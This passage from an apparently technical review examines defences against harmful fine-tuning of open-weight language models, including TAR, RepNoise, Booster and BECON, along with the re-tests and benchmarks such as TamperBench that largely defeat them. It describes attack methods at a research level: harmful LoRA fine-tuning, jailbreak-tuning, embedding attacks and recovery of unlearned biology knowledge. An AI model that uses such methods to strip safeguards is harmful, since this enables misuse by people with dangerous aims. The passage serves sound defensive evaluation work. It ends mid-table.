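Qi and colleagues also questioned whether the defences had removed any hazardous knowledge. TAR's developers had measured this knowledge with the standard WMDP method, which gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so GPT-4o or a person identified the option it had chosen. Without further fine-tuning, the first public version of TAR's biology model got more than 45% right when scored this way, compared with about 25% under the standard method.

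This is good evidence that the standard score understated what the model could do, but weaker evidence that its answers relied on knowledge of biology, because always choosing the longest option scores about as well.

The second version of TAR's model no longer had this weakness, but it treated harmless biology questions as dangerous. Qi and colleagues found that it had also lost noticeable ability on a wider range of tasks than its developers had tested, and that it answered some harmful requests the original Llama 3 would have refused.

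In their other test, they fine-tuned on data that did not contain the restricted material, as in the earlier relearning experiments. For RepNoise, they used two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand this kind of fine-tuning. Differences in the examples and training code may explain the disagreement.

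For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on the text its developers had used to preserve harmless knowledge. Accuracy on hazardous questions largely recovered with both the developers' code and the Hugging Face program. However, if they used a version of the text from before TAR's developers removed hazardous material, part of the recovery could have come from new information in the text. The RepNoise result doesn't have this problem, though it concerns the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

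### The exchange with the defenders

Qi and colleagues contacted both groups of defenders to check that the re-test applied their methods correctly. They reported results for the second version of TAR's model by default, as its developers had asked. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the developers thank five of the researchers behind the re-test for useful discussions.

TAR's developers have also narrowed their claim. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the abstract of the published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". The developers still describe TAR as the first method to be robust under the tests they considered. The re-test does not contradict this, because the claim covers only their own attacks.

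The re-test may not apply fully to the final TAR models. Qi and colleagues describe 28 attacks in the original biology tests, while the later results cover 26 attacks on retrained models. They examined TAR only in biology because that was the only subject for which the developers had published a model. Some of the original attacks remained harder against TAR than against an undefended model, and Qi and colleagues accept that such defences might require more resources from an attacker. They dispute the claim that the defences withstand a determined attacker who can fine-tune freely.

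### Fifteen defences and their models of an attacker

Qi and colleagues' re-test did not settle whether RepNoise and TAR were unusually fragile. Zloczower and colleagues looked at fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. They sorted the defences by how the training objective represents a future attacker. KT-IPA appears twice in the table because it combines two of the approaches.

| How the defence represents the attacker | Defences |
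|---|---|
| A change of limited size to the parameters or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Someone who needs the information in the model's activations | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| A short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Someone whose progress on harmful text should damage general ability | SEAM, SDD |

Most defences that represent the attacker as a limited change minimise a loss of the form

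max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_ability(θ)

Here δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the defender considers, and L_ability is the loss on ordinary tasks. Training looks for parameters where even the worst change in Δ leaves the model safe. VAA, for example, disturbs the parameters while focusing on the safety examples that the model currently handles worst. LoX aims for similar stability without additional training, by moving the parameters further in the main directions that safety training had already moved them.

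Defences that remove information instead minimise

L_align(θ) − βL_harmful(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

where R_purge is a penalty on useful structure in the activations on harmful text, and α and β set the weights. In RepNoise, this penalty measures how far those activations are from random noise.

The categories overlap. The table groups AntiDote with the limited changes, but AntiDote trains against a network that generates harmful adapters, so it also resembles the methods that simulate attacks.

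Zloczower and colleagues argue that all these defences have the same weakness. Each one shapes the model's behaviour near the released parameters, along a short simulated path, or through a relationship between gradients that holds at release. Nothing in the released model stops an attacker from training it beyond the region the defender prepared. If they are right, protection should weaken as an attack continues, but we cannot infer from their argument when this will happen, or rule out a defence whose protected region is large enough to make an attack impractical.

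### Three passes with the same attack

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues built six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on each of four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B).

The researchers attacked the models with LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps, and they saved the model at 21 points. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

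At each saved point, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 unseen requests with a version of the StrongREJECT grader. They measured general ability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests, including MMLU. They plotted both against the amount of training and called the results cost curves.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Even a defence that prevented most of the harm would still show a rise, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

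Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay an attack but do not prevent it. The delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, over the same part of training as in the undefended model.

Some results were more favourable to the defenders. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
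|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed on Llama 2, since the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP on Zephyr, the attack made the model harmful again, but the model lost about an eighth of its measured ability. That is far from the collapse into a single repeated word that CTRAP's training aims for.

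VAA on Qwen3 hindered the attacker much more. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while ability dropped to roughly the level of guessing on four-option questions. Measuring harmfulness alone would not have shown that the attack had ruined the model.

VAA on Zephyr was the only case in which a defence held throughout, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model had lost more than a third of its measured ability before any attack, compared with undefended Zephyr's score of 0.664. The researchers also point out that three passes are still a limited attack, so a longer one might have succeeded.

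The study is also limited by its use of a single random seed for each run and the same harmful dataset and training objective for all the attacks. The attacker trained for longer by repeating the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment did not test the effect of more varied data. The researchers used the ability questions to choose settings for four of the defences, which makes those questions a less independent test.

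Zloczower and colleagues didn't choose settings for Booster and CTRAP in this way, but used the last version of each saved before training stopped. Both methods need careful tuning, so better-tuned versions might have lasted longer. SAM-unlearning's developers designed it to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests, so its result is weak evidence of how well it works for its original purpose.

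The experiment did not include TAR, MLAC or SEAM. Its only two look-ahead defences, Booster and CTRAP, rehearse a single step, so it provides no direct evidence about longer rehearsals such as TAR's 64 steps. It also left out RepNoise and the other method that removes information. The case against RepNoise and TAR therefore rests on the earlier re-test, and neither group attacked SEAM.

### What a sound test needs

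A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the same attack succeeds on the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues tried the settings of a 100-example attack from the 2023 study of refusals by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, using harmful examples from BeaverTails. This attack raised the undefended Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 0.04 to 0.06, too little to test a defence, so they switched to stronger attacks. A tester should attack an undefended copy with the same data, settings and number of steps, and report both results.

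Repeated runs are necessary because one failed attack may only be bad luck, whereas one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail. If an attack works one time in five, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, and a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance. Zloczower and colleagues' use of a single seed therefore matters more for VAA's success on Zephyr than for the defences that failed. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating the attack and reporting the defence's worst result.

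The tester also has to vary the settings, including the learning rate, its schedule, the optimiser, the data, and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Well-tested training code reduces the risk that a bug weakens the attack. Averaging over many attacks can hide the ones that work. Only 2 of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues describe for TAR used LoRA, although LoRA largely defeated the defence. If two attacks reached 65% accuracy and the other 26 stayed at 25%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like almost complete protection.

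Testers have to increase the amount of training until more of it stops helping the attacker or would require unrealistic resources. Zloczower and colleagues take this rule from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Testers in that field plot an attack's success against its number of steps and check that doubling the steps makes no difference.

However, a single long run does not fairly test every shorter attack. The early checkpoints in Zloczower and colleagues' runs were saved while the learning rate was still rising, on a schedule planned for 3,375 steps. An attacker who planned to stop after 300 steps would use a different schedule and might do better. A fair estimate of the minimum compute needed for an attack should therefore use separate runs, each tuned for its own length, and count the failed runs needed to find good settings.

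Measuring a model's ability as well as its harmfulness, both before and throughout the attack, keeps researchers from mistaking a broken model for a successful defence or a successful attack. At the highest learning rate Rosati and colleagues tried, the defended and undefended models both scored 0.00 for harmfulness because neither could still write fluently. In their main test, a network with random parameters scored up to 0.86 after training on 10,000 harmful examples, more than the undefended Llama 2. The researchers explain that it had only learned to imitate the harmful text in its training data.

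Developers should also state which attacks their claims cover. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could similarly state the methods, data and number of steps that a defence withstood. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against methods that involve no fine-tuning. Even a narrow claim can be useful. A defence that fails against a determined attacker might still stop ordinary users from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, and a developer could test that claim with harmless data.

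## Benchmarks that run the same attacks on many models

The re-tests showed that a small change to an attack can reverse a result. Papers use different attacks, so nobody can rank two defences by their published scores. Benchmarks deal with this by running the same attacks on many models and grading the results the same way.

### Claims in different units

Hossain and colleagues looked at the original tests of four defences: TAR, Vaccine, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations. They checked each paper for three common measures of safety, and no two papers shared any of them.

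Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that defenders often report that a model resisted harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other researchers, the best resistance that Casper and colleagues know of is around several hundred steps. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put it at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

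Part of this gap comes from comparing steps with examples. Each step uses a batch of examples, so at 16 per step, one pass over 10,000 examples takes 625 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports. Still, the narrowing of TAR's claim suggests that the gap is real for some defences.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. To their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning attacks before release, so for most models any such evidence has to come from outsiders.

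### What fine-tuning found that prompting missed

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same eleven attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They made 64 of these versions by applying eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology and saving the model at eight points in each training run. The other was a TAR model that its developers had published. Five of the attacks used prompts meant to draw out the unlearned knowledge. The other six changed the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted the least important 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on encyclopedia text or biology papers.

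To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

General ability is a weighted average of conversation quality, which counts for half, and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, which count for a quarter each. Circuit breaking lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by only 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by almost as much, 0.42, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so its score is 0.09.

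The table shows the version of each model with the highest unlearning score. The first three numeric columns give percentage accuracy on the hazardous questions. Gradient difference raises the loss on text to be forgotten and lowers it on other text. ELM trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, and PB&J removes chosen directions from the activations.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model | MMLU (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
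|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |

For five of the eight methods, the best prompt raised accuracy by no more than two points. Changing the circuit-breaking model brought its accuracy back to within four points of the original, but a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Every method except TAR lost between 31 and 47 points of its protection. For six methods, a single gradient step on biology papers without hazardous content recovered more than 25 points. One step on harmless text can hardly teach that much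 biology, so this is further evidence that most unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model.

Che and colleagues say that all the fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. All of these are far below the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues give as the limit of the best defences.

Fine-tuning also helped to estimate what prompts might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of the 65. A company that never publishes its weights could therefore fine-tune a copy of its model to get a cautious estimate of what users might extract by prompting. Fine-tuning also takes little compute compared with the automated prompt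 searches, which needed between 630 and 25,600 passes through the model.

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of the same Llama model that other people had trained, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Each of those eight failed under at least one attack, and fine-tuning again worked better than the best single-message prompt attack on every one.

TAR was the only unlearning method to resist fine-tuning. The paper reports the best attack's gain as eight points in one place and more than ten in another, both small. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable. Most of this damage did not show up on multiple-choice tests. The model's MMLU accuracy was ten points below the original's, while its conversation score fell from 7.8 to 1.2. The comparison may be unfair to TAR, because eight of the nine TAR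 models were trained for only 200 outer steps with 16 simulated attack steps in each, whereas the developers used 750 and 64.

### How TamperBench searches for the worst case

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is about refusals. Its main test covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a built-in defence. For these, TamperBench uses the weights that the defenders published, which avoids errors in rebuilding the defences.

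The nine attacks fall into four groups:

- Harmful fine-tuning, with full fine-tuning, LoRA, or full fine-tuning on a French translation of the data.
- Jailbreak-tuning, in three versions, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that all carry the same added cue or framing.
- Harmless fine-tuning on text from books, with full fine-tuning or LoRA, to imitate accidental damage.
- An embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

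Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples and up to 1,024 steps. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose later settings. Eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models at 40 trials each come to 6,720 runs. The embedding attack needed seven to eight times as much compute per run, so it used one fixed set of settings.

The researchers then applied their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining trials. The search optimized only for harmfulness, so some of its 40 trials may have tested settings that ruined the model. An attacker who optimized for both harmfulness and preserved capability might do better than the published figures.

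### Results across 21 models

Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86–0.90. They averaged 0.82–0.85 across the malicious attacks, so an attacker did not need to find the most effective attack.

The most effective attack was a version of jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training. It gave the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the models with 7–8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, to an average of 0.35 for undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct.

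Some models look more resistant than they are because the StrongREJECT score combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. A high score can also overstate an attack's effect. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, reached 0.90 but had scored 0.64 before the attack.

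Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. Qwen models with this training were usually a little less harmful after an attack than their base models, but the opposite was true for Llama.

A simple search over settings already brings harmfulness scores near 0.9, so a meta-learned starting point could add little to them, though it might reduce the number of steps. TamperBench does not measure the number of steps needed, only how harmful a model can become within the limits.

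### TAR in the benchmark

Three of the five published defences generally failed to reduce harmfulness after an attack: circuit breaking, LAT, and ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training. CRL, which groups a model's activations on harmful prompts together, had an average harmfulness score of 0.85 under malicious attack, the same as the undefended model. It helped more against accidental damage, averaging 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. An earlier summary of the benchmark on *Saad Hossain*, a publications page of the research organisation FAR.AI, named CRL the strongest defence.

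TAR did better than the others. Its published model had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The difference was larger with a second automatic grader, under which average harmfulness was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. The simulated attacks therefore seem to have made refusals somewhat more durable.

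However, the TAR model was much less capable than the undefended Llama even before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with about 0.45. Most questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 0.10. Part of the loss came from formatting, because 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't give the letter of an option, often writing out the option's text instead, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. When a language model regraded the answers by their content, the score rose to 0.24, still 47% below the undefended model.

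This affects how much weight to give the 0.12. The 10% limit is relative, so an attack on TAR had to preserve only what little ability was left. The low starting score also meant that the TAR model could lose only about ten correct answers on the 560 test questions, compared with about 25 for the undefended model. A few lucky or unlucky answers could therefore decide whether a trial counted. In any case, an attacker would have little reason to choose the TAR model while the original Llama is available to download.

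Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, mostly with the settings from the original papers, and applied each to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They attacked the 21 resulting models with the same searches.

- TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which retrains only the neurons most involved in refusing) stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B.
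- T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine for selected layers, and CTRL, which rewrites the training data, cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

A defence can fail because it was rebuilt badly, so the researchers checked their versions against the original tests. Booster clearly passed, lowering harmfulness after one attack on Llama 2 7B from 0.18 to 0.03. TAR had only a slight effect, even against attacks from its developers' own refusal tests (0.72 compared with 0.76). The researchers found no benefit from RSN-Tune with either their own code or the original. Models trained with CTRL probably lost ability because of the training data or settings, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage.

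*INSEP* (2026) reports much the same result from a smaller shared test. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, every defended model ended within 0.07 of the undefended one. Because the results were so similar, the paper left harmful fine-tuning out of its main comparison.

### Small budgets and fine-tuning services

Several of these defences, including Booster, assume a weaker attacker than TamperBench does. To allow for this, Hossain and colleagues designed a weakened LoRA attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. They found the attack settings that did the most harm to an undefended model, then searched for the defence settings that best withstood them. They then ran new searches for the most effective weak and full-strength attacks on the tuned defences.

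They tuned Booster and a version of TAR from another research group's code. That version simulates one attack step instead of 64, so it is closer to Booster than to the original TAR. The table shows their reported improvements under the weakened attack.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, default settings | Harmfulness, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
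| One-step TAR, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Against the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every combination of defence, settings and model. Tuning the settings therefore made a large difference to one model under a small attack, but hardly any under a large one. This agrees with Booster's original tests, where protection shrank as the customer supplied more data.

The weakened attack is unrealistic for published weights but plausible for a fine-tuning service, which can cap the length of training and may screen out all but a few harmful examples from a customer's file. With the batch size from TamperBench's main tests, 64 steps use 1,024 examples, about 20 of which would be harmful. A defence that withstands this weaker attack would usefully add to a provider's other safeguards.

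One good result is not enough to rely on, though. Tuned Booster still left Llama 3 8B at 0.41. The weakened and full attacks differ in both the number of steps and the share of harmful data, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two a provider most needs to control. It also used plain harmful examples, while a customer trying to evade screening would probably disguise them. The original jailbreak-tuning attack mixed just 2% harmful data into harmless data, but TamperBench ran it only with purely harmful data. Running it with 2% harmful data against tuned Booster would be a better test for a fine-tuning service.

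Protection also reduced the models' ability. Tuning made the loss smaller in five of six cases, but Booster still lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, or about 18% of the original score. This exceeds the benchmark's limit for losses from an attack.

### Limits of the benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Che and colleagues used only versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, and TamperBench's main test includes no larger models. Hossain and colleagues ran harmful LoRA fine-tuning on two larger models, with 30 trials each. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. This suggests that size alone does not protect a model's refusals, but neither model had an added defence.

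A single harmfulness score also leaves out much of an attack's effect. Changes in StrongREJECT scores after an attack correlated only moderately (0.66) with changes on a test of willingness to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Che and colleagues found that recovery of hazardous knowledge on WMDP poorly predicted recovery on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute.

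Both benchmarks mainly evaluate the model that an attack produces. *TamperTest*, another framework for open-weight models, instead tracks safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one measure of resistance. Unlike TamperBench's worst-case score, this measure would give credit to a defence that only delays an attack.

TamperBench also leaves out models that lack the relevant knowledge. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can score close to 1 on StrongREJECT once it complies, because a confident wrong answer can be specific and convincing. The benchmark's results are therefore not evidence against the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Che and colleagues did test knowledge, but all their models had learned the biology before unlearning it.

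## What optimisation theory says about slowing fine-tuning

Most of the defences that failed in longer tests had slowed the attack without stopping it. In a short test, a slowed attack can look like a failed one. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each fine-tuning step removes a tenth of the distance to the harmful optimum, the value at which the harmful loss is lowest. After 4 steps, 66% of the distance is left, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. A tester who stopped there would think the defence was sound, but after 50 steps only 0.5% of the distance is left and the defence would look worthless.

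Now suppose a better defence cuts progress to a hundredth of the remaining distance per step. After 50 steps, 61% of the distance remains, and the attacker needs 459 steps instead of 44 to cover 99% of the original distance. The attack takes about ten times as long, but every step still brings the model closer to the optimum.

### Curvature and the condition number

The curvature of a loss is the rate at which its slope changes. If the loss is ½h(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the optimum, the curvature is h, and one gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the distance to θ* by 1 − αh. In the first example αh is 0.1, so an attacker who raised the learning rate tenfold would reach the optimum in one step. If αh were 1.5, the step would overshoot and land half as far away on the other side. If αh were above 2, every step would end further from the optimum than it began and training would diverge,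 so the learning rate has to stay below 2/h.

A model with one parameter can't be protected in this way, because the attacker can always set the learning rate α to 1/h, where h is the curvature. With several parameters, a steep direction can limit progress in a shallow one. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) has a curvature of 100 in x and 1 in y, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.02 for x to converge. At 0.01, x reaches its best value in one step, while each step moves y only 1% of the remaining distance to its own.

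For a real model, the curvatures are in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and here they are 100 and 1. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, σ_max/σ_min, so here it is 100. If the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is 1/σ_max, then after t steps

‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

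When κ is 1, one step is enough. If the curvature of x were 10,000 instead of 100, y would need about 46,000 steps to cover 99% of its distance.

### Immunising a model through its condition number

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used this bound in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* to define what it means to immunise a model. Two of them had earlier built IMMA, which protects image generators by simulating the attack. The new method works directly on the curvature, without simulating an attack.

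They analysed a simple case. The model's feature extractor, which is everything before the final layer, is a matrix θ. The attacker leaves it alone and trains a new final layer by gradient descent to minimise squared error. The Hessian of the attacker's loss is then θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX and X is the attacker's data. K describes how much the data vary in each direction. A model counts as immunised if it meets three conditions:

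- The condition number for the harmful task is much larger with the feature extractor than with the raw data.
- The condition number for the permitted task is no larger than with the raw data.
- The model still performs about as well on the permitted task.

For example, suppose that K has 100 and 1 on its diagonal for the permitted data, and 1 and 100 for the harmful data, so both condition numbers are 100. A feature extractor that shrinks the first direction to a tenth changes the diagonal of the permitted Hessian to 1 and 1, and that of the harmful one to 0.01 and 100. The condition numbers become 1 and 10,000, which makes the permitted task easier to learn and the harmful one much harder. If both datasets had 100 and 1 in the same order, their Hessians would be identical for every θ, so no feature extractor could make only the harmful task harder. How well immunisation can work therefore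 depends on the angles between the main directions of variation in the two datasets. Earlier researchers had a similar problem when they tried to block blond hair without also blocking brown hair.

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

R_well = ½(σ_max² − average σ²), for the permitted Hessian

R_ill = 2/(average σ² − σ_min²), for the harmful Hessian

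Lowering the first penalty makes the curvature more even, and lowering the second makes it less even. They proved that a small enough gradient step on either penalty moves the condition number in the intended direction, as long as the relevant extreme singular value is unique. They report that the method also worked on ResNet and ViT, two kinds of deep image classifier that the analysis doesn't cover.

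The linear case also shows a weakness of immunisation. If θ is invertible, it loses no information, so both the permitted and the harmful task can still be learned as well as before. Immunisation makes the harmful task's solution slower to reach by gradient descent but doesn't remove it, and a linear problem with squared error can be solved exactly without gradient descent.

### Why a large condition number isn't enough

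The bound above is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so it guarantees fast training when κ is small but doesn't guarantee slow training when κ is large. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a defender also has to consider how steep the harmful loss is around the released model.

For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) has a condition number of 100 everywhere, but the first optimisation step depends greatly on the starting point.

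| Starting point | Loss | Length of gradient | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | 50.5 | 100 | 0.49 |
| x = 0, y = 10 | 50 | 10 | 49 |

One step from the first point removes 99% of the loss, even though y hardly moves, but one step from the second removes only 2%. If a model becomes harmful once most of the harmful loss is gone, a large condition number protects only a model that starts at the second point.

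Nguyen and colleagues derived a lower limit on how much harmful loss remains after t + 1 steps. For κ above 2 and all but very small learning rates, it has the form

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ × initial loss − c × G

Here both losses are measured from the minimum, G is a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths during the attack, and c increases with the learning rate. If the gradients are large, the right-hand side can fall below zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. To guarantee a slow attack, the defender needs both a large condition number and small gradients, which Nguyen and colleagues call a plateau.

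A small gradient might seem to mean that the model has almost learned the harmful task. But the same assumptions give

‖∇L‖²/(2σ_max) ≤ L − L* ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min)

where L* is the lowest possible loss. At the second starting point in the table, this places the loss between 0.5 and 50, and the true value is 50. The smaller σ_min is, the further a model with a small gradient can be from the harmful optimum.

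These results assume a strongly convex loss and an attacker who computes each gradient from all the data at once. Neither assumption holds for language models. G also includes the gradients at every step of the attack, but a defender can shape them only near the released parameters. Defenders can therefore use the lower bound to decide what to aim for, but not to certify a real model.

### How BECON works

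The defence that Nguyen and colleagues built on this analysis, BECON, minimises

L_align(θ) + λ₁L_plateau(θ) + λ₂ min‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ max‖gₖ‖²

L_align is the usual alignment loss. L_plateau makes BECON partly a look-ahead defence. It is almost the same as Booster's penalty on one simulated harmful step, but gives extra weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

The last two terms are a proxy for the condition number, because the Hessian of a language model is too large to compute. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and calculates the average gradient gₖ of each. The squared length of a group's gradient is a rough measure of curvature in that direction. Training decreases the smallest squared length and increases the largest, which should spread out the singular values. Increasing the largest gradient works against the plateau term, so the weights have to balance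 the two.

To check that the substitute works, the researchers measured the singular values for part of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. During training, the smallest fell and the largest rose, as intended. They didn't measure this in the larger models in their main tests.

### BECON's results

The first tests simulated a fine-tuning service in which a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and the provider fine-tunes the model on them with LoRA for 20 passes. For harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of responses that a moderation model judged unsafe.

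| Model and customer's task | Ordinary alignment | Booster | BECON, condition-number terms only | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 36.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, news | 34.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 23.9 | 9.1 | 20.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, film reviews | 40.8 | 28.5 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, news | 39.9 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 32.1 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
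| Qwen2 7B, film reviews | 33.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, news | 31.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 14.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine cases, with accuracy on the customer's task close to Booster's. The table gives less support to the theory behind BECON. The main experiment testing its terms separately used Llama 2 with mathematics, where the condition-number terms alone barely reduced the harmful score and the plateau term alone cut it to 10.4%. In every other row, the condition-number terms alone achieved at least 70% of the full method's reduction. With mathematics on a newer model, Qwen3 4B, they produced a lower harmful score than the full method (3.1% compared with 4.8%).

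This doesn't show that the condition number was responsible either. One of those terms shrinks a harmful gradient, so it also helps create a plateau. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama 2, harmful scores were two to four points higher than with ordinary alignment. The combination of terms works well in this setting, but the experiments don't clearly separate the two explanations.

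BECON did much worse against an attacker who had the weights and trained only on harmful examples. The figures below are harmful scores for Llama 2 7B after LoRA fine-tuning.

| Passes over the data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
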